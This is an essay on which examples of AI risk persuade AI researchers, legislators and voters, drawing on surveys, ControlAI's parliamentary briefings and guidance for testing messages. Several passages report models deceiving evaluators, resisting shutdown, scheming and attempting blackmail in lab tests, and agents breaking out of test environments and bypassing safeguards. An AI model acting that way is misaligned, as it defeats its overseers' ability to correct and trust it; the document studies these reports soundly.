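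Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans who use AI to do harm or AI agents that do harm on their own. After a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. The successful Engagious script had used the same order, listing human misuse first among its future dangers and AI acting alone last.

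## Which examples persuade AI researchers

Unlike most people in those polls and focus groups, AI researchers have trained models, and they want different things from an example. If a speaker says that a machine would resist shutdown, a researcher is likely to ask what in its training would make it resist, and whether any existing system does. An analogy with dragons or alien birds gives researchers nothing to test. They also know what current systems get wrong, so they may stop believing a story when it assumes an AI that plans flawlessly.

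### How worried researchers already are

The best-known figure for how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is comes from a survey of 2,778 of them that AI Impacts ran in 2023. Kestin and Soares, who adapted one of its questions for their Harvard audience, report that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. The Americans in AI Impacts' casual survey of arguments gave higher starting estimates on a similar question, so researchers seem less worried than the public but far from dismissive.

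Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that questions like these steer people towards existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every researcher who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth. This is a good defence of the wording, but it doesn't show that researchers would have brought up extinction without being asked.

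In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 2% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1% people losing their agency. These last four categories cover at most about 10% of answers, and fewer if some answers were counted in more than one.

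The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news. Both teams also had their own views. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while they want policymakers to stop speculating about future dangers and work on those already causing concern. Only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan's team contacted completed its survey, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to respond.

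One researcher surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues was not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about people who use much stupider AI for their own benefit. Someone like this may doubt that such a machine will ever exist. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. About 5% of that half named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype. In a smaller survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% of 475 members of a leading AI association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The paperclip story assumes a highly capable AI, so many of these researchers would have rejected its first premise. AI has advanced a great deal since then,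 and fewer of them may reject it now.

More recent evidence is less exact. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could favour this without expecting extinction. MIT Sloan describes a study that asked 272 international experts to assess AI risks and found catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. The 2023 survey is still a common reference point for the probability of extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers.

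### The same scenarios, rated by experts and voters

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from privacy violations to the collapse of civilisation. To recruit the experts, the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three top machine learning conferences. They offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and 1.5% took part.

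Voters gave higher ratings on both questions, and the gap was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. The two groups mostly agreed about the order, however. Both thought existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much worse if they happened. (The ordinary Americans and Britons whom Hoes and Gilardi questioned had rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so this result may depend on how the researchers ask.)

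Voters and experts disagreed most clearly about misuse and existential scenarios. Voters thought misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, was both more likely and more damaging than experts did, even allowing for voters' higher ratings in general. They also thought existential scenarios were more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about likelihood need to discuss causes, while those who disagree about impact need to discuss consequences. An expert who already accepts that extinction would be terrible therefore needs an explanation of how it would start, rather than a more harrowing description of it.

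The ratings also suggest that voters connect dangers more readily than experts do. Voters who expected misuse also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Experts judged these probabilities more independently. Voters may therefore follow a speaker from a present harm to a larger one more easily than researchers, who want an argument for each step. But correlations between ratings can't show how either group would respond to a speech.

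*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged 71 short scenarios, including one in which AI considers humans a threat. Each person rated a random selection of 15. Experts generally thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario overall. The two groups judged criminal use of AI similarly but differed over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. Criminal use may therefore be a safer opening example for a mixed audience.

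### Readings that researchers preferred

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Later that year Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductory readings and talks. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which was usually produced by machine learning researchers and tended to be more technical and less philosophical.

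A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first. Ajeya Cotra's essay about the child who inherits a company ranked near the bottom, although an explainer built on the same analogy had done well in Wilson's pilot. The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies addressed different questions, and Cotra's essay contains much more than the analogy. With only 28 participants, replacing a few could also have changed the ranking. Both of Gates's studies are now mostly of historical interest, because participants judged arguments about systems far weaker than today's.

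### Severin Field's experiment

Field used 42 of the Gates interviews to find researchers' most common objections, and turned nine of those objections into statements for a new survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

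Participants rated the nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field's software randomly assigned one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that deals mainly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
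- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

At least one study has randomly assigned AI researchers to different reading material, and it found no significant effect. Concern rose slightly after the reading, and the vivid scenario produced much the same response as the WIRED article. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but it did not clearly change their beliefs more than the others did.

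The experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference between the passages. 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups' final answers would often miss a difference of less than a full point on the five-point scale. The passages also differed in author, subject and style, so even a clear difference in results would not have shown which kind of example works. A better test would give researchers the same argument with different examples, such as the paperclip machine, the boat-racing program and the Hugging Face break-in.

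The written comments give more detail about what put people off. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, because the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. When asked about misconceptions, one participant named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". The film comparisons seemed to help participants in the Engagious groups, but they may put researchers off.

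### Two outlooks on AI

Field describes two outlooks among the participants. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group also wants AGI sooner.

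The groups overlap a good deal. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show where researchers in different jobs part ways:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
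|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation, the premise that the paperclip story explains best. They disagree far more about whether people could still switch the machine off. The story assumes they couldn't but doesn't explain why. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their averages are imprecise, but the gap is large. For an academic audience, an example in which people try to correct a machine and fail would probably be more useful than another explanation of why a machine might want to survive.

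Many participants did not know the theory behind the warnings. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract incorrectly gives that 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept. More participants (47%) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Yet 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many researchers must accept something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. A speaker can therefore explain the idea without using the term.

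Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link between knowing a concept and worrying about catastrophe was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated. Worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and the sample included some people who work on it. The reading experiment gives Field's explanation little support, though five minutes with an excerpt is too short to learn much about the subject.

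### Vague concepts and toy examples

Some sceptics know the arguments very well. Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and he wanted AI safety research to keep growing. But in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that the classic arguments were weaker than the money and careers devoted to them would suggest.

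He thought they relied on fuzzy concepts, such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments that are poor evidence about real machines. Without a precise definition of a goal, nobody can check whether a particular system has a dangerous one. He also doubted that a single system would suddenly leap far ahead of everything before it. Engineers already train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so he wondered why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

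His best example is about aeroplanes. If a plane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, all but one of the more than 10^30 possible combinations leave at least one window open. Yet we don't expect to fly with the windows open, because engineers choose designs that work. In the same way, we can infer little about the goals AI systems will have from the fact that most possible goals are bad for humans. Whether their goals are harmful depends on whether the process that produces them favours harmless ones.

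Defenders reply that evidence from current systems also has limits. Steinhardt distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which considers very advanced systems and tolerates thought experiments that would be implausible today. He argues that larger systems often behave in qualitatively new ways, so researchers who look only at current ones will miss some dangers. The researchers in the Gates and Burns study liked his posts best, so they don't seem to reject thought experiments when a fellow researcher explains the need for them.

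More recently, defenders have pointed to experiments. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which presents a poll of voters, summarises their argument that in controlled tests, frontier models already pursue goals their operators did not set, deceive evaluators and resist shutdown. Such experiments answer part of Garfinkel's criticism, because a researcher can study the danger without first settling what a "goal" is. She can define resistance to shutdown as, for instance, disabling a particular script, then repeat the test and count how often the model does it.

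Staged tests are toy examples too, even if the models in them are real, and they don't show that abilities will leap ahead suddenly. Garfinkel expected that if progress was gradual, people would see smaller failures they could learn from before a disastrous one. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, but it also supports the claim that the danger is real.

Some researchers now argue from a mechanism they can observe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement doesn't mention paperclips or extinction. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023,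 it explains how the danger would arise. We can't tell whether the explanation persuaded anyone, since the signatories work in the field and may already have agreed.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea of AI systems designing better AI systems seemed abstract and futuristic until recently, but that companies are now starting to pursue it. Conitzer argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead. A researcher who asks for the mechanism behind AI risk can now get a concrete explanation of how AI might speed up its own development, but a much vaguer one of why that would end in disaster.

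## Which examples persuade legislators and officials

Unlike a researcher, a politician who accepts an argument about AI risk has to repeat it to colleagues, journalists and voters, some of whom would like to make her look foolish. She also has to say who is responsible and what she would do about it. An example is therefore more useful to her if she can retell it without being ridiculed, if it involves someone who is responsible, and if some measure would plausibly have helped.

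The paperclip maximizer is easy to retell but also easy to mock. Nobody has built the machine, so a committee has no one to summon, and the story doesn't suggest a law. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suits a politician much better. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions about the attack. He could call OpenAI's test, and its reported failure to take mitigating measures once it discovered the incident, "reckless" without needing a theory of machine goals.

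Some officials want to see a danger for themselves. CivAI, a nonprofit, demonstrates AI misuse to lawmakers, and Michael Moore, who runs information security for Arizona's secretary of state, used its training tool with county election officials. More people now tell him that they really get it. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he says in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. This is Moore's own impression. A deepfake also shows people misusing AI, so it may not make loss of control easier to believe.

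### What ControlAI told British parliamentarians

The fullest account of how legislators respond to talk of extinction comes from ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, ControlAI's García Martínez briefed more than 70 politicians, split roughly evenly between MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional chatbot use, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes.

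She opens by reading out the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and handing over the list of signatories. Politicians scan the names, and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner doesn't have the authority to make the case alone. Scenarios such as an AI escaping containment can also seem abrupt this early. After the statement, she explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line ("AI is grown, not built"). She then describes laboratory tests in which models schemed against their developers, and often brings an article about them from The Times.

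She also uses everyday examples, but to argue for the remedy. Engineers have to prove that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, so AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe. She keeps these comparisons short because otherwise the conversation moves from AI to bridges.

Most of the objections she met concerned whether AI is capable enough and whether somebody would stop it in time. One parliamentarian was confident a company's board would halt any system that posed unacceptable risks. Others suspected technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

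One in three of the politicians she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, although people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. She concluded that campaigners should be candid, writing that if you believe humanity faces extinction, "you are not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact".

The rate later rose to about one in two, according to Andrea (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Practice may have improved the pitch, and AI was in the news more. Signing also becomes much less risky for a politician as the list grows.

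ControlAI talks plainly about extinction in the meeting, but the statement it asks people to sign is considerably easier to defend. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A politician who signs it is reporting what experts said about extinction, while she herself claims only that superintelligence threatens security and that Britain should regulate. If a journalist laughs at her, she can point to the Nobel laureates.

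In all of this, the campaign is judging its own work. Members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found wrote the longer assessment and let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they disclose both facts. They compared the campaign with eight others and found that it had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast. But the other campaigns differed in subject, period and demands, so the comparison gives little evidence about which message works.

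Members who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk aren't a random sample of Parliament either. García Martínez first looked for people interested in AI and only later wrote to everyone. The 48.5% success rate also leaves out many supporters. If there were about 160 meetings, as lgonza's figures suggest, that rate would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed without being persuaded in a briefing.

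Lawmakers' signatures have not yet changed UK government policy. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government declined, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Lord Goldsmith, who signed the letter, submitted a written question about international regulation the same day. The answer of 28 September, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), restated the policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. ControlAI drafted the bill, and such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

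Part of the problem may be that ControlAI's campaign mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, who can embarrass a government but can't make it legislate. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI.

### Catastrophe on the official record

Politicians used to be more uncomfortable with talk of extinction. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman one of Altman's own old warnings, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term". He replaced the warning with a danger his voters would recognise, though he wasn't making fun of it.

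In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A few months later, a bipartisan group of US senators released a roadmap for AI policy, published by the Office of Sen. Schumer. Its introduction included "doomsday" among the potential risks, but only after jobs, existing law and national security.

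The Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, who had ControlAI's help with his speech, opened the 8 January debate by quoting a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (official record, republished by the website Parallel Parliament, 2026). Quoting MI5 was shrewd because it made the warning hard to dismiss as science fiction. Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, then agreed with a colleague's concerns about chatbots and children, but added that "like all of us I am even more worried" about superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

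Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI for its support, asked for an international moratorium in a debate on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger gave the most outlandish speech, describing machines that seize power grids, use pathogens as leverage and eliminate people who get in their way. He anticipated ridicule, saying, "Many AI experts consider such scenarios possible, not mere science fiction."

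The peers who doubted the moratorium questioned whether it was practical and did not ridicule the scenarios. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real but thought a moratorium was impossible in the short term, partly because the United States would not help while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and wanted the government to consult on regulating the next generation of models instead. A more frightening story would not have persuaded these two, because they wanted a measure that could work.

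Citing authorities seems to help more with legislators than with voters. Warnings from AI executives did not persuade conservatives in the first Engagious focus groups, and expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested. But legislators can also quote experts to defend their own positions against criticism. We can't be sure that the experts convince them too, because the examples politicians use in speeches may not be the ones that changed their minds.

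Examples also become less accurate when legislators repeat them, even when a weaker version would have been enough. The Bishop of Hereford told the Lords that early examples of "super AI" had gone as far as "threats of blackmail to their programmers". This resembles Anthropic's blackmail test, but that test used an ordinary commercial model and a fictional executive. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the larger 2023 survey, the median estimate was mostly 5%.

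By November the House of Commons had real events to cite. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, begins with the benefits of AI and a warning that people won't adopt what they don't trust. It cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, then moves directly to ten gaps in British law, on matters including compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to halt deployment. The committee had opened its inquiry in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, which it then put to current representatives of the AI companies, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The incidents gave the committee what a politician needs from an example, so it could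 make its case without a takeover story.

Legislators can worry about both near and distant harms. Six days after Sobel introduced his ban, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, while Sobel's own article calls superintelligence a national security threat. At a congressional discussion that April, members worried about chatbots handling government data and about pornographic deepfakes before turning to existential concerns, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One congressman feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force, which would also be a loss of control, though few campaigners would have chosen that example.

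### From one death to a law

Several laws have followed the deaths of teenagers, but no law has yet been based on a story about superintelligence. Molly Russell was 14 when she killed herself in November 2017. In early 2019 her father began to speak publicly about the posts on self-harm and suicide that Instagram had shown her, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

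Her story gave politicians a child everyone could picture, a company to question and an obvious demand. But the process had started before her death. The government had published its first proposals on internet safety the month before, and children's charities and others were already campaigning. Her death probably made the law harder to abandon and kept attention on children.

The Act applies to search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. Companies must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from material that harms children, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but it doesn't require developers to test whether their models would evade human control. In the January debate Lord Stevenson complained that Ofcom has to work through codes of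 conduct, which take too long, and said he couldn't see how it would cope with superintelligence as well.

California's law on companion chatbots has a similar history. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a state senator introduced the bill the following January. Adam Raine died in April 2025, too late to have prompted the bill, but his parents sued OpenAI in August, a few weeks before the final vote. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Families can sue over violations. None of these duties concerns an AI that acts against its developer's wishes.

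| Example | Who is responsible | Result by late 2026 | Bears on loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molly Russell's death | Social media companies | Online Safety Act, in force | Hardly at all |
| Deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine | Chatbot companies | California's chatbot law, in force | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | A senator's questions; support for a committee's recommendations | Yes |
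| Superintelligence that escapes control | Whoever builds it | Sobel's bill, without government support | Yes |

Everyday harms have produced narrow laws, while the broad proposals have not passed. Four well-known cases don't support much more than that. Many deaths lead to no law at all, and the Online Safety Act took six years after Molly Russell's death, three times as long as ControlAI has been giving briefings. The momentum is not confined to Britain, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with the same aim in both countries.

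### What officials themselves say

Surveys avoid the problem of studying only politicians who agreed to a meeting about extinction. In the first quarter of 2026 the consultancy Teneo had 102 MPs choose which of six arguments against greater use of AI would most persuade MPs. It also asked 2,004 British adults which of the six was AI's most important drawback. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) gives these results:

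| Argument | MPs | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% | 22% |
| Unpredictable harms | 29% | 24% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% | 15% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% | 13% |
| Electricity and other resources | 8% | 6% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% | 11% |

The top two were about two MPs apart, so they effectively tied. One is the everyday danger of scams and abuse. The other is that AI is outpacing regulation and may do "large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict", which is close to a loss of control but doesn't describe a particular machine or plot. Surveillance and bias came last, although they are as much a present harm as fraud, so familiarity is clearly not enough to make a harm persuasive in Westminster.

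MPs were guessing what would persuade their colleagues. They may guess well, but the survey didn't measure whether any argument changed minds. In a separate experiment, Teneo randomly assigned members of the public to read one of five arguments in favour of AI or none. People rated the argument that Britain can develop AI safely as highly credible and relevant, but only 45% of those who read it supported AI, the same share as among those who read nothing. Teneo advises companies on how to win such debates, and it surveyed MPs before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have moved unpredictable harms up the list.

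Local officials in the United States had different priorities a few years earlier. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and published the results in 2025. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Republican support for regulation grew to a majority between the two surveys. County officials and MPs have different jobs, and AI changed enormously in the years before Teneo's results, so the contrast doesn't show that Americans care more about surveillance.

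### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned legislators to hear about either extinction or a familiar harm from AI. The closest study is a field experiment published in 2023 by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails offered a story about AI, some offered expert information, and others only described the organisation. Stories and expert information drew about equal engagement, and both drew more than the plain description. But the researchers measured actions like clicking a link, which take almost no effort, and they didn't compare outlandish examples with everyday ones.

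ControlAI could run a better test fairly easily. García Martínez already keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and varies the rest, judging the results partly by when people take notes. The group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. If it had randomly chosen one of two opening examples for each briefing, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share who signed. Detecting a smaller difference would take more meetings, and politicians who discuss the briefings with each other could make the effect harder to measure.

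The ControlAI figures show that, contrary to a common belief, some lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction, at least when it attributes the claim to famous scientists and asks for something specific. The figures can't show whether more would have signed a statement about children or fraud, because ControlAI never offered them one.

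## How to test an example before using it

Few organisations meet hundreds of lawmakers, as ControlAI does, but many can afford to test an example on members of the public. The usual method is a survey experiment like Scott Alexander's test of essays on AI risk. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a research network, explains that randomly assigning people to texts lets us interpret differences between the groups as effects of the texts, plus some random noise. Most of the work is making the texts comparable and recruiting enough people to distinguish their effects from the noise.

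### A procedure for a small organisation

1. Fix the claim and the audience. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to test. A usable claim would be "companies may lose the ability to shut down an AI system that runs essential services", and a usable audience would be British adults who rarely follow news about AI. Without a fixed claim, the organisation can count any rise in worry as a success, even worry about something it never meant to warn about.

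2. Choose one main outcome in advance. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, it was overall concern about AI risk, and the answers to all the other questions were secondary. An organisation that asks 20 unrelated questions about a useless text still has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. It should also decide beforehand which groups to compare and whose answers to leave out, and publish the plan.

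3. Write versions of equal length and quality, or the better-written text may win whatever its example. Hou and colleagues edited the same passages into two versions, which kept the substance constant while the style changed. A separate small group should then say whether the texts come across as intended. The researchers behind *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* used 81 people for a check of this kind. They kept it out of their main studies because such questions can change how people read a text or give away the hypothesis.

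4. Add a placebo text. It shows how much answers change when people read something and fill in a survey, without any warning. Alexander's placebo essay had nothing to do with AI. A dull explanation of how AI recommends songs might work better, because it also brings AI to mind. If a warning beats that text, a mere reminder that AI exists can't be the whole reason.

5. Assign people at random, using software. If participants choose their own text, the groups may differ before anyone starts reading. Groups can also drift apart later. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of one group and 19% of another, and those who remained may not have been equally careful readers. It is safer to check attention before the text appears and then keep everybody.

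6. Measure again after some weeks, because a change that disappears by then is of little use to most campaigns. Some participants will disappear too, as 35% of Alexander's did within about a month. The follow-up should not mention the text, since a reminder could revive its effect.

7. Include a real action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots encourage British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Willing participants went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and clicked to sign. The researchers counted only those who finished.

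The last step matters because the text that changes the most minds may not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. In a second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective of eight strategies at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did.

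Older evidence is more encouraging. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, cite a review by Daniel O'Keefe of studies that compared two messages. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons. The chatbot result may not conflict with this, because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 percentage points, and it is hard to find a correlation with something that barely varies. An organisation that wants signatures should still count them when it tests an example.

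### Separating strangeness from size of harm

Many organisations will want to compare a message about extinction with one about jobs. That test can show which message works better but not why, because extinction is both stranger and far worse than unemployment. If the jobs message does better, the organisation won't know whether to describe a smaller catastrophe or just a less strange one.

A two-by-two test separates the two properties by using all four combinations. In the messages below, every event involves electricity and happens within ten years, so nearness in time stays the same. The scores are invented averages on a 1-to-10 worry scale.

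| Event | Harm | Message | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Limited | Within ten years, a faulty AI system could shut down the power grid in one town for a day, closing its shops and schools. | 5.0 |
| Familiar | Catastrophic | Within ten years, a faulty AI system could shut down power grids across the world for a year, killing most of humanity. | 6.0 |
| Strange | Limited | Within ten years, an AI system secretly copying itself could drain the power grid in one town for a day, closing its shops and schools. | 4.8 |
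| Strange | Catastrophic | Within ten years, an AI system secretly copying itself could drain power grids across the world for a year, killing most of humanity. | 5.2 |

Catastrophic harm adds 1.0 point when the event is familiar and 0.4 when it is strange, an average of 0.7. Strangeness subtracts 0.2 points when the harm is limited and 0.8 when it is catastrophic, an average of 0.5. Researchers call these averages main effects. The difference between 1.0 and 0.4 is the interaction, which here means that people respond less to the size of a harm when the event is strange.

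If the organisation had tested only the first and last messages, the nearest equivalents to "jobs" and "extinction", it would have found a difference of 0.2 points and might have concluded that the choice hardly matters. But that difference combines a gain of 0.7 for size with a loss of 0.5 for strangeness. A gain of 0.1 for each would also produce 0.2, as would a loss of 0.3 for size and a gain of 0.5 for strangeness. Each combination would call for a different message, and the two-message test could not tell them apart, however many people took part.

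The four sentences are not perfectly matched. A worldwide blackout is less familiar than a local one, so the separate small group should rate how familiar each is. The self-copying system also acts on purpose and the faulty one doesn't, so a difference in their effects might be due to intent. A second set of messages could address this by describing criminals who use AI to shut down the grid, which is deliberate but familiar. Several sets are worth writing anyway, because a single set can't separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of the particular story. If single sentences are too weak to change anyone's views, the organisation can expand each into a page and keep the same design. After the test, the organisation should tell participants that the scenarios are invented.

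### How many people the test needs

The number depends on how much people's answers vary and how small a difference matters. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the organisation wants to detect a difference of 0.5 points between two texts. That is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the texts are equally good, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. These two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

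People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = about 392

Halving the difference to 0.25 points quadruples the number to about 1,568, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

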